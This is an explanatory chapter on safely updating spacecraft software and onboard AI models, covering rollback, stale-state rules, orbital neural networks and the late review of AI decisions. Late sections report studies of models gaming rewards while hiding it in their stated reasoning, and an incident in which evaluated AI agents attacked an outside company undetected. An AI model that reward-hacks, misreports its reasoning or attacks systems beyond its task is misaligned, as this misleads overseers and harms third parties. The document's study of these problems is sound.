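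The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. A readout had revealed the original, harmless mismatch. A second readout after the June correction, compared word by word with the intended contents, would have shown changes at addresses the team had not meant to change. The board also wanted periodic reviews of whether the control settings still suited the spacecraft's current state.

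On both spacecraft, the fallback relied on data that an ordinary update could overwrite. Viking's automatic transmission used the antenna directions, and Mars Global Surveyor's contingency mode the emergency angle. A fallback gives better protection if its settings are stored in memory that routine commands cannot change.

### A safe update, step by step

Missions differ in the details, but a careful update has eight steps.

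1. Authenticate. The sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the spacecraft checks it. Each message also carries a counter, so the spacecraft can refuse a recording of an old, genuine command.
2. Receive in pieces. The ground software numbers the pieces of a large file. After each pass, the spacecraft reports which ones are missing, and the team resends only those.
3. Verify. The spacecraft computes a checksum, a short number derived from every bit of the file, and compares it with the one the team sent. Random damage gets past a good 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases.
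4. Store. The new version goes beside the old one, which keeps running.
5. Check preconditions. The spacecraft might require a certain battery charge, a particular installed version, and no drive in progress.
6. Activate. The change takes effect at a set time, such as 09:00 tomorrow, or after an event, such as the end of a drive.
7. Confirm. The new version has to start, pass its health checks and exchange data with Earth.
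8. Return. If confirmation does not come before a deadline, the spacecraft goes back to the old version.

The first three steps establish that the spacecraft holds exactly what the team sent. The faulty updates to Viking and Mars Global Surveyor would have passed all three, because the mistakes were in the commands themselves.

A spacecraft should therefore confirm an update only if it receives a new command from Earth after activation. Viking's charging routine might have run correctly while the antenna pointed away from Earth. If the lander had kept a copy of its old memory and restored it after two weeks without a command, it might have recovered by itself. The timer that triggers the restoration has to run in a part of the system that the update doesn't change, or a bad update can disable it.

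Going back to the old version doesn't undo everything the new one did. If the new software has moved an arm or rewritten a data file in a new format, the old software may start in a situation it was not designed for. Engineers need to test going back to the old version as well as installing the new one.

Engineers can add another check between storing an update and activating it by reading back the spacecraft's memory. In October 2023, engineers were preparing to send the two Voyager probes a patch for the computer that controls their orientation. NASA acknowledged that the patch could overwrite essential code. The team spent months checking it and planned to send it first to Voyager 2, whose data are less valuable because it is closer to Earth. They planned to load the patch on 20 October, read back the memory to check that it was in the right place, and wait until 28 October to send a command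 to test it.

### When a pass is missed

A large update may need dozens of passes, and some of them will probably fail. If a file needs 27 passes and each has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that the first 27 all succeed is only about 25%. The team will need about 28 passes on average if the spacecraft keeps the pieces it has already received, but 60 if every failure means starting again.

The spacecraft must never activate an incomplete file, even when its scheduled activation time arrives. It should keep the old version and report the missing pieces. The same applies to files that depend on each other. If a new planner requires a new parameter file, the spacecraft should activate both or neither.

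A daily plan also needs an expiry time. If Tuesday's plan arrives on Wednesday, its drive may begin from a place the rover has already left. The rover then needs something safe to do until the next window, such as making weather observations from a standing list.

The deadline for confirmation must also allow for missed passes. With one contact each sol, a three-sol deadline allows for two missed passes. Work on ground antennas can cause much longer gaps. According to NASA, only one dish, in Canberra, can send commands to the Voyagers. It was due to be offline for most of the period from 4 May 2025 through February 2026, with brief returns to service in August and December. If a good update had been sent just before the work began, with a two-month deadline, the spacecraft would have discarded it because nobody could have confirmed it in time.

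A shorter deadline limits how long a bad update can cut off a spacecraft, but it leaves less room for lost contacts. It is better to set each update's deadline from the actual contact schedule than to use one figure for all updates.

### When the spacecraft has changed since the team wrote the update

An update can arrive intact and still be wrong because the team wrote it for a spacecraft in a different state. For example, a hypothetical rover stops work when its battery falls to 40% and saves the remaining energy for overnight heating. Monday evening's records show that the battery has a capacity of 100 watt-hours (Wh) and that heating uses 25 Wh a night. The team decides that the rover can safely work until the battery reaches 30%, and gets the same result from a simulation that starts from Monday's records.

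On Monday night, a quarter of the battery fails. The new rule reaches the rover on Tuesday morning, before any record of the failure reaches Earth.

| | Battery the team last saw | Battery on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 Wh | 75 Wh |
| Left for the night under the old 40% rule | 40 Wh | 30 Wh |
| Left for the night under the new 30% rule | 30 Wh | 22.5 Wh |
| Needed for heating | 25 Wh | 25 Wh |

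The old rule is still safe, but the new one leaves the rover 2.5 Wh short. The new rule passes authentication and the checksum, and a battery at 30% is what the team expected.

A precondition would catch this case. The 30% rule needs a capacity of at least 83.3 Wh, so the team could add some margin and tell the rover to activate the rule only if it measures 90 Wh or more. On Tuesday the rover would reject the update, keep the 40% rule and report why. But the precondition would not catch a battery failure on Wednesday, because the rover would already have accepted the new rule.

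The team could also write the rule in terms of the energy the rover needs. "Stop work with 30 Wh left" means 30% of the healthy battery and 40% of the damaged one, so the rule is safe in both states. It still works only if the rover estimates its remaining energy accurately and the night is no colder than the team assumed. If a night required 35 Wh of heating, the 30 Wh reserve would run out, so the rover also needs fault protection.

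heise online's *NASA shuts down another instrument on the first Voyager probe* reports that Voyager 1's power dropped unexpectedly after a routine roll on 27 February 2026, and that a further drop would have triggered its undervoltage protection. Signals take more than 23 hours to reach the probe, so any command that arrived in the first day or so after the drop had left Earth before anyone knew of it. On 17 April, the team switched off a science instrument to save power, according to JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026).

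Fault protection can itself make the ground team's information about a spacecraft out of date. In October 2024, it apparently switched off one of Voyager 1's two radio transmitters. After regaining contact, NASA said that finding the underlying cause could take days or weeks. Until then, the team had to plan commands without knowing why the spacecraft's settings had changed.

A refused update causes another mismatch if the team assumes that it worked. Suppose the battery limit is 40%, update A lowers it to 30%, and update B lowers whatever limit is in place by five points. If the rover refused A, B sets the limit to 35% instead of 25%. B should either set the limit to 25% directly or require A to be installed first, so that the rover refuses B if it refused A. Refusals also cause problems, as Perseverance's team found when the rover rejected a plan file sent by an unusual route.

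### Size and risk

The table compares five kinds of update at an uplink rate of 2 kilobits a second, with ten-minute passes. The sizes are invented.

| Update | Size | Sending time | Passes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 100 bytes | 0.4 seconds | 1 | A wrong value stays in force until someone notices |
| Daily plan with goals | 10 kilobytes | 40 seconds | 1 | Poor choices until the plan expires |
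| Software patch | 200 kilobytes | 800 seconds | 2 | Damage to functions that share memory or timing with the changed code |
| Model weights | 4 megabytes | 16,000 seconds | 27 | Errors on inputs that nobody tested |
| Complete flight software | 20 megabytes | 80,000 seconds | 134 | Loss of any function, including communication |

The weights take up 4 megabytes, or 32 million bits. At 2,000 bits a second, sending them takes 16,000 seconds, or 26.7 passes of 600 seconds each.

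Viking's link was far slower. The spacecraft received commands at 4 bits a second, usually in a 15-minute session about once a week. A session of that length could carry at most 450 bytes, so a 10-kilobyte plan would have needed 23 sessions, or more than five months.

The size of an update is a poor guide to its risk. A few misplaced numbers led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, while a much larger daily plan would have expired within days. A team should ask how long the change will last, which functions it can affect, and whether the spacecraft can still receive commands from Earth if the change is wrong.

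If a command names a setting, such as the maximum tilt, the flight software can look up the setting's memory address and reject an impossible value. Mars Global Surveyor's team instead used a direct memory command, which specified the address itself. Engineers can use this method to repair almost anything, including software that no longer works, but it bypasses the address lookup and the value check.

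Teams can shorten an upload by sending only the differences, as the Pathfinder team did in 1997. With a neural network, they might replace only the last layer. If that layer holds 10,000 of the 4 million weights, at one byte each, the update takes 40 seconds instead of 27 passes. But the differences work only with the exact version the team made them from. Applying them to any other version produces software or a model that nobody has tested, so the spacecraft should verify the finished result as well as the file it received.

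### Voyager 1's untested repair, 2024

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Controllers could tell that it was still receiving commands and otherwise working normally. In early March 2024, they sent a "poke", a command that prompted one of the spacecraft's computers to return a copy of its memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that about 3% of that memory was corrupted. This computer packages science and engineering data for transmission, and the corrupted memory held some of its software.

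One failed chip had put 256 words of memory out of use, according to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft*. Voyager 1 had a spare for the affected computer, but the spare's memory had failed in 1981. Engineers had to move the lost code elsewhere in the working memory, where no single gap was large enough for all of it. They split the code into sections, added jumps so that it would run in the right order, and changed every reference to its old location.

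The team couldn't test the code, so they checked it only by reading it. Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that no development tools, hardware testbeds or software emulators remained for this computer. Building a detailed simulation would have delayed the repair.

The team began with the code that packages engineering data and sent it on 18 April. Signals took about 22.5 hours each way. On 20 April, NASA reports, the team could read Voyager 1's condition for the first time in five months. It took the second step of the repair on 19 May, and by 13 June all four working instruments were returning science data, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

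Sending untested code was a reasonable risk here because the data were already unreadable and the probe could still receive commands through a system that the patch did not change. If the relocated code had failed, the team could probably have tried again. Starting with engineering data also meant that the first success would help engineers check the later steps. The same risk would have been much harder to justify for the computer that points Voyager's antenna. For that computer, the team had spent months on checks and planned a trial on Voyager 2 first.

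The engineers were moving known code to new places, so they could compare the new version with an original that had worked for decades. Because a new planner or detector has no such original, the success doesn't show that inspection is generally enough.

### Updating a rover without losing the old way of working

Mars rovers have more room for new software, but an installation can interrupt the mission for days. NASA announced in April 2023 that Curiosity's team had stopped science and imaging from 3 to 7 April to install an update with about 180 changes. It was the rover's first major update since 2016. Some changes only corrected the wording of messages to Earth. Others reduced wheel wear and let the rover process images faster while driving, so it spent less time stopped between moves.

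Installing a function and switching it on can be separate steps. According to Waldram, Perseverance's ground team began planning with constraints on 25 August 2023, nearly six weeks before the onboard planner took control. The planner's authority then grew in stages, and the functions the team chose not to use remain on board but switched off.

Waldram explains that if some of Perseverance's work could not run under the new planner, the team would have to maintain the old method too. The ground software would have to support both methods indefinitely, staff would need training in both, and each switch between them would need its own procedure. The extra complexity would lengthen planning and make command errors more likely. The team therefore looked for every task that only the old system could do and aimed for a minimum working solution for each. In August 2023 it also rehearsed switching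 in both directions.

Some exceptions came from the hardware. Turning one heater on or off puts extra load on the rover's sample-handling arm, which can disturb the arm's force sensor and trip fault protection. So the team has to force the rover to stay awake across several activities when the planner would otherwise let it sleep. This instruction looks odd, and an update that removed it to save energy could damage the arm.

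### Replacing and retraining neural networks in orbit

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a team can often change the network's behaviour without changing the program that runs it. The European Space Agency (ESA) tested this on OPS-SAT, a small satellite it operated from 2019 to 2024 to try out new software. In one public competition, entrants received a fixed network design and a small set of labelled pictures from the satellite, and tried to produce the best weights. The organisers later ran a winning model on board.

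The design was EfficientNet-Lite0, which has about 4.7 million weights. At one byte per weight, the file would take 32 passes to send over the 2-kilobit link above, but about two and a half minutes at 256 kilobits a second, a practical rate for a satellite in low Earth orbit. Teams operating spacecraft near Earth can therefore replace a whole model in a single pass, while a deep-space team may need weeks.

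In work published in 2023, Gonzalo Mateo-García and colleagues completed the full cycle with a flood-mapping network on a satellite operated by D-Orbit. They had trained the network on pictures from other satellites. They downlinked a few pictures from the D-Orbit satellite's own camera, used them to retrain the network on Earth, sent up the new version and ran it on new pictures. They demonstrated that a team could adapt a model to its satellite's camera, but they had too few pictures to establish how well the model would work in every season and landscape.

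ESA's Φ-sat-2, launched in August 2024, is designed to let operators install and update applications after launch, including ones that detect clouds, ships and wildfires. The applications are kept separate from the software that controls the satellite, which limits the harm a faulty model can do. For example, a faulty ship detector wastes observations but should not be able to turn the antenna away from Earth.

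New weights are harder to inspect than a new rule. An engineer can read that a battery limit has changed from 40% to 30%, but a list of 4 million changed numbers gives no such summary. The team has to run both models on the same test pictures and look at where the results differ. An overall score can hide a serious loss, as this invented test of a cloud detector shows:

| Pictures | Old model correct | New model correct |
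|---|---|---|
| 900 of ordinary land and sea | 810 (90%) | 873 (97%) |
| 100 of ice | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 933 (93.3%) |

The new model is better overall but much worse over ice, so the update will do harm if the satellite spends the next month photographing Antarctica. This is the same problem as the stale battery rule, since a model can do well on its test set and fail on the scenes the spacecraft now photographs.

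If the spacecraft has enough power and memory, the team can run the new model beside the old one before putting it in control. The old model keeps making decisions while the new one only records what it would have done. If the two disagree on 50 of 1,000 pictures, the team can request those 50 first. It should also request a few on which they agree, because both models may make the same mistake.

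Some satellites have trained models on board. In 2022, OPS-SAT's flight control team reported training models on the satellite to protect its camera from sunlight, using readings from its light sensors. In 2023, Vít Růžička and colleagues described training a small model on another D-Orbit satellite. They left a larger network unchanged and used it to compress pictures into short lists of numbers, then trained the small model on those lists. The larger network took 0.11 seconds to process an area 4.8 kilometres square.

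Training a model on board avoids a large upload, but the ground team then has to recover a record of the trained model. If the satellite trains its model overnight, by morning it is running a policy that nobody on Earth has sent or tested. To replay a decision, the team needs either the weights in use at that moment or the exact training data, their order, the starting weights and any random seed. The weights of a small model are easy to send. At four bytes each, 129 weights take up 516 bytes, which can be sent in about two seconds at 2 kilobits a second. At that rate, a 4-megabyte model would need the same 27 passes on the downlink as on the uplink, and it could change again before the last pass ended.

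## Learned models and language models under late review, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, neural networks have chosen where satellites point, and language models have begun to run in orbit. Much of the policy reviewers must check is now a set of weights, which nobody can read as rules.

### Choosing a view within 90 seconds

From July to September 2025, JPL tested a method called Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite from Ubotica and Open Cosmos. The satellite photographs the ground ahead, finds the clouds, and turns its camera towards the clearest part before passing over it. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) reports that the whole process takes under 90 seconds, with no human involvement.

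Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, set out the method shortly before the first flight:

1. The ground team computes a table that gives a roll angle, or sideways tilt, for each part of the view.
2. The satellite pitches forward by 40 to 50 degrees and takes a picture. From an altitude of 500 kilometres, it will pass over that ground 60 to 90 seconds later.
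3. The computer reads out a reduced version of the picture while the satellite starts turning back.
4. A convolutional neural network, a type that recognises patterns in images, marks the cloudy pixels.
5. A program averages these marks along the direction of flight, which gives one cloud figure for each strip from left to right.
6. It adds up the figures inside a window of fixed width, tries every position, and looks up the roll angle for the lowest total.

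The image analysis must finish within six seconds. The table in step 1 must also account for the Earth's rotation, which can move the target 42 kilometres sideways in 90 seconds.

*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault discovered in flight. The camera records its colour bands one after another, and the bands did not line up at a steep forward angle. The team switched to a network that needed only one band and began testing a correction for the others.

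The team had flown eight tests by 29 August and called the demonstration a success. It did not report how often the chosen view was clearer than the one straight below, the obvious measure of benefit. The basic idea is older. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already uses a second camera to steer its main instrument away from clouds.

A reviewer can recompute most of a Dynamic Targeting decision because only step 4 uses a neural network. In a hypothetical case, the window is three strips wide and the network misses thin cloud over two of them.

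| Strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, according to the network | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Cloud really there | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The program picks strips 3 to 5, which total 0.6 in the network's figures. Recomputing from those figures gives the same answer, so it reveals no error. With the true figures, those strips total 1.8, and strips 5 to 7 would have been better at 1.5. The reviewer can discover this only from the forward picture, so the satellite has to send down that picture as well as the final one.

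### A neural network steering a satellite

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned the German satellite InnoCube to a commanded direction. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. They trained the network entirely in simulation. The satellite turns by spinning its three reaction wheels in the opposite direction. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, such as the pointing error and the wheel speeds, and sets the torque for each wheel.

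In the first tests, the satellite could not run a stored list of commands, so operators had to control it live during passes of at most 12 minutes. Later they let it run unsupervised for up to 15 minutes. A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the telemetry and would switch the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. The satellite would then drift until an operator reset it. Drifting was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and generates power even while tumbling.

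On 17 December, the network turned the spacecraft seven times in one unsupervised run. Each time, the spacecraft settled to within one degree of the target after 44 to 96 seconds. The team then simulated the same turns from the recorded starting conditions. The last six turns each left 82 to 84 seconds of steady pointing before the next command in the simulation, compared with 24 to 76 seconds in orbit.

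The team deliberately left several wheel faults out of the simulation to test whether the network could handle them without retraining. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and it became unreliable at low speeds. Telemetry from 8 December shows the network commanding one wheel to speed up and the wheel failing to respond for several seconds. Because the telemetry contained both the command and the wheel's speed, reviewers could tell that the hardware was at fault.

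### Language models in orbit

*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a language model aboard the International Space Station that helped control a computer's temperature. A small neural network adjusted the computer's processor cores from moment to moment. The language model, which had 1.5 billion weights, reviewed summaries of the network's performance and recommended one setting, which controlled how much the network experimented.

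In early trials, the language model sometimes took about ten minutes to answer. The station passes between sunlight and shadow about every 45 minutes, so advice could arrive after conditions had changed, and the first runs in orbit went poorly. Mousist reports that the system beat its baseline, the same network without the language model, once the advice was matched to the length of the orbit. The language model never controlled the processor directly, which limited the damage a bad answer could do.

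On 16 April 2026, a model that handles both images and text classified and described scenes on board the satellite YAM-9. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) identifies the model as Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and claims the first demonstration of its kind. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) also reports on the test. A written description is far smaller than an image and could give reviewers some account of images that never reach Earth, but they can't check its accuracy from the text alone.

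*Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) offers a better record for review. The SpIRIT satellite replaced its cloud-detection model with an adapted version, using only evidence gathered in flight. The system sent thumbnails of ambiguous cases to people and ran the old and new models on the same images. Reviewers could therefore see which results the update had changed, but they would still need to know where the clouds were to tell which model was right.

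Companies are testing AI with wider control of spacecraft. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) announced a test of an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low Earth orbit that August. There is still little evidence from space on language models, and the survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) lists the scarcity of representative tests in orbit among the main obstacles to using these models.

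### The Mars drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove routes that a generative AI model had planned on Earth. People checked and approved the plans before uplink, so the drives are an example of prior approval, not late review.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the team used Anthropic's Claude model. Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

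JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners" and does not mention any changes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. The two accounts are compatible if JPL was referring only to the first version of the route.

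JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. If Anthropic is right, the drivers' review was more than a formality because they had evidence that the model lacked.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve route-planning time. Neither account compares the two routes with routes people planned independently for the same ground. The drives therefore show that the model could produce a usable plan, but not that it planned as well as a person.

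Part of each drive did need late review, because the rover's own navigation software steers around obstacles between waypoints and the team sees those choices only afterwards. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes Caspian, a tool that shows the drivers why the rover took one path over the others it evaluated. NASA has also published a map of the second drive that shows the planned and actual routes on one orbital image.

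### Rerunning a network

Routine telemetry may not contain the inputs that a rerun needs. InnoCube's network made a decision every second, using the satellite's state at that moment and one second earlier. The team's published telemetry has one sample every two seconds, so it never contains both states. The team could estimate the missing states, but the rerun would no longer be exact.

Saving all the inputs would have taken little space. A 15-minute run has 900 sets of 39 inputs, which take up about 140 kilobytes at four bytes a number, compared with 105 kilobytes for the network itself. For a network that processes whole images, the inputs could be too large to send, as they were on EO-1.

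InnoCube can store several networks and switch between them on command, so a log that records only "network controller on" would not show which weights to use in a replay. The weights of ASTREA's language model had been rounded to four bits each, so a copy on Earth with more precise weights would be a different model, even if it had the same name.

Two computers can get slightly different results from identical weights and inputs because they round after each addition and may add the numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep many more digits, but a network performs so many additions that results from a flight processor and a ground computer may differ in the last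 few digits.

The disagreement usually matters only when a choice is close. If two windows of cloud have totals of 0.600 and 0.601, a tiny disagreement could reverse their order and cause the camera to point elsewhere. In a language model, the effect can grow because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

Language models often choose words partly at random, too. The model gives every possible next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word) a score z, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the highest:

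probability of a word = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all the words

A language model choosing between two words whose scores differ by 1 picks the lower-scoring word 27% of the time at temperature T = 1, 3% of the time at T = 0.3, and almost never at T = 0.05. If the scores differ by only 0.1, it still picks the lower-scoring word 12% of the time at T = 0.05. A low temperature therefore does not guarantee the same output twice, so the spacecraft should save the full output as well as the random seed.

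*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) measured how stable such choices are. It put ten spacecraft problems to three language models through an online service, asking each question three times at temperature 0.05 and three times at 0.3. It defined stability as the share of answers that matched the majority. Three answers are too few to judge stability, because a model that gives a different answer one time in five would still give three matching answers about half the time.

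A reviewer would learn more from many reruns. If a model makes a harmful choice in 6 of 200 reruns from the recorded inputs, its choice in flight may have been an unlucky draw, but the policy still has about a 3% chance of choosing harmfully each time that situation occurs. A spacecraft that met the situation 16 times a day would make the harmful choice about once every two days.

### When a model writes its own reason

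The instructions for ASTREA's language model required a one-line reason for each choice. They also included explicit rules, so a reviewer could check part of the answer against them. In a published sample, episodes averaged 5.6 steps. The rules classed anything under ten steps as low processor use, so a reason that cited high use would be wrong.

When Perseverance's scheduler leaves out an activity and logs a lack of energy, an engineer can recompute the energy check that excluded it. A language model's stated reason is more text from the same model. It may describe the calculation that led to the choice, or it may be plausible, and even accurate, when the choice had another cause.

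Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

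One model was trained in six artificial settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

A second study found far fewer problems with ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two reversed. A model that answers yes both times has given a false justification at least once. The rate of these systematic contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

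Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the first test, which looked only at cases where something improper had influenced the answer, and almost perfectly on the second, which measured how often contradictions arose without a planted hint. The first result is more worrying for late review, because a reviewer most needs to know the reason for an answer when something has gone wrong. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

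A reviewer can test a stated reason with counterfactual reruns. Suppose a language model on a rover cancels a drive and gives a battery charge of 35% as the reason. The ground team reruns the decision 100 times under each of three conditions, with these invented results:

| Inputs | Drives cancelled |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 90 of 100 |
| Battery charge changed to 80% | 88 of 100 |
| An old wheel warning removed from the log | 12 of 100 |

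The old warning accounts for most of the cancellations, and the battery made almost no difference. If the team had believed the model's stated reason and raised the battery reserve, the rover would have kept cancelling drives. The model never mentioned the warning, so the test depends on someone thinking to remove it.

Another approach keeps language models out of routine decisions in flight. *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026), a paper on tracking objects in satellite video, proposes making the routine choice of settings on the ground and sending it up as a stored skill. The satellite applies the skill, and an agent with limited powers handles only exceptions and new goals. The paper claims only level E3 on the European scale for the routine choice, but the design gives the reviewer a fixed procedure to check.

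### Discovery delays on Earth

AI agents on Earth can also act for days before the people responsible for them find out. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, seven to nine days after the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible.

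That is roughly ten times the 19-hour correction delay in the Mars example, and it came from monitoring and disclosure, not signal travel. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment if it had known what they were doing. The public learned of the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own system.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later used the records to reconstruct the attack in detail, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. It counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. METR was less certain why they had joined, but concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.
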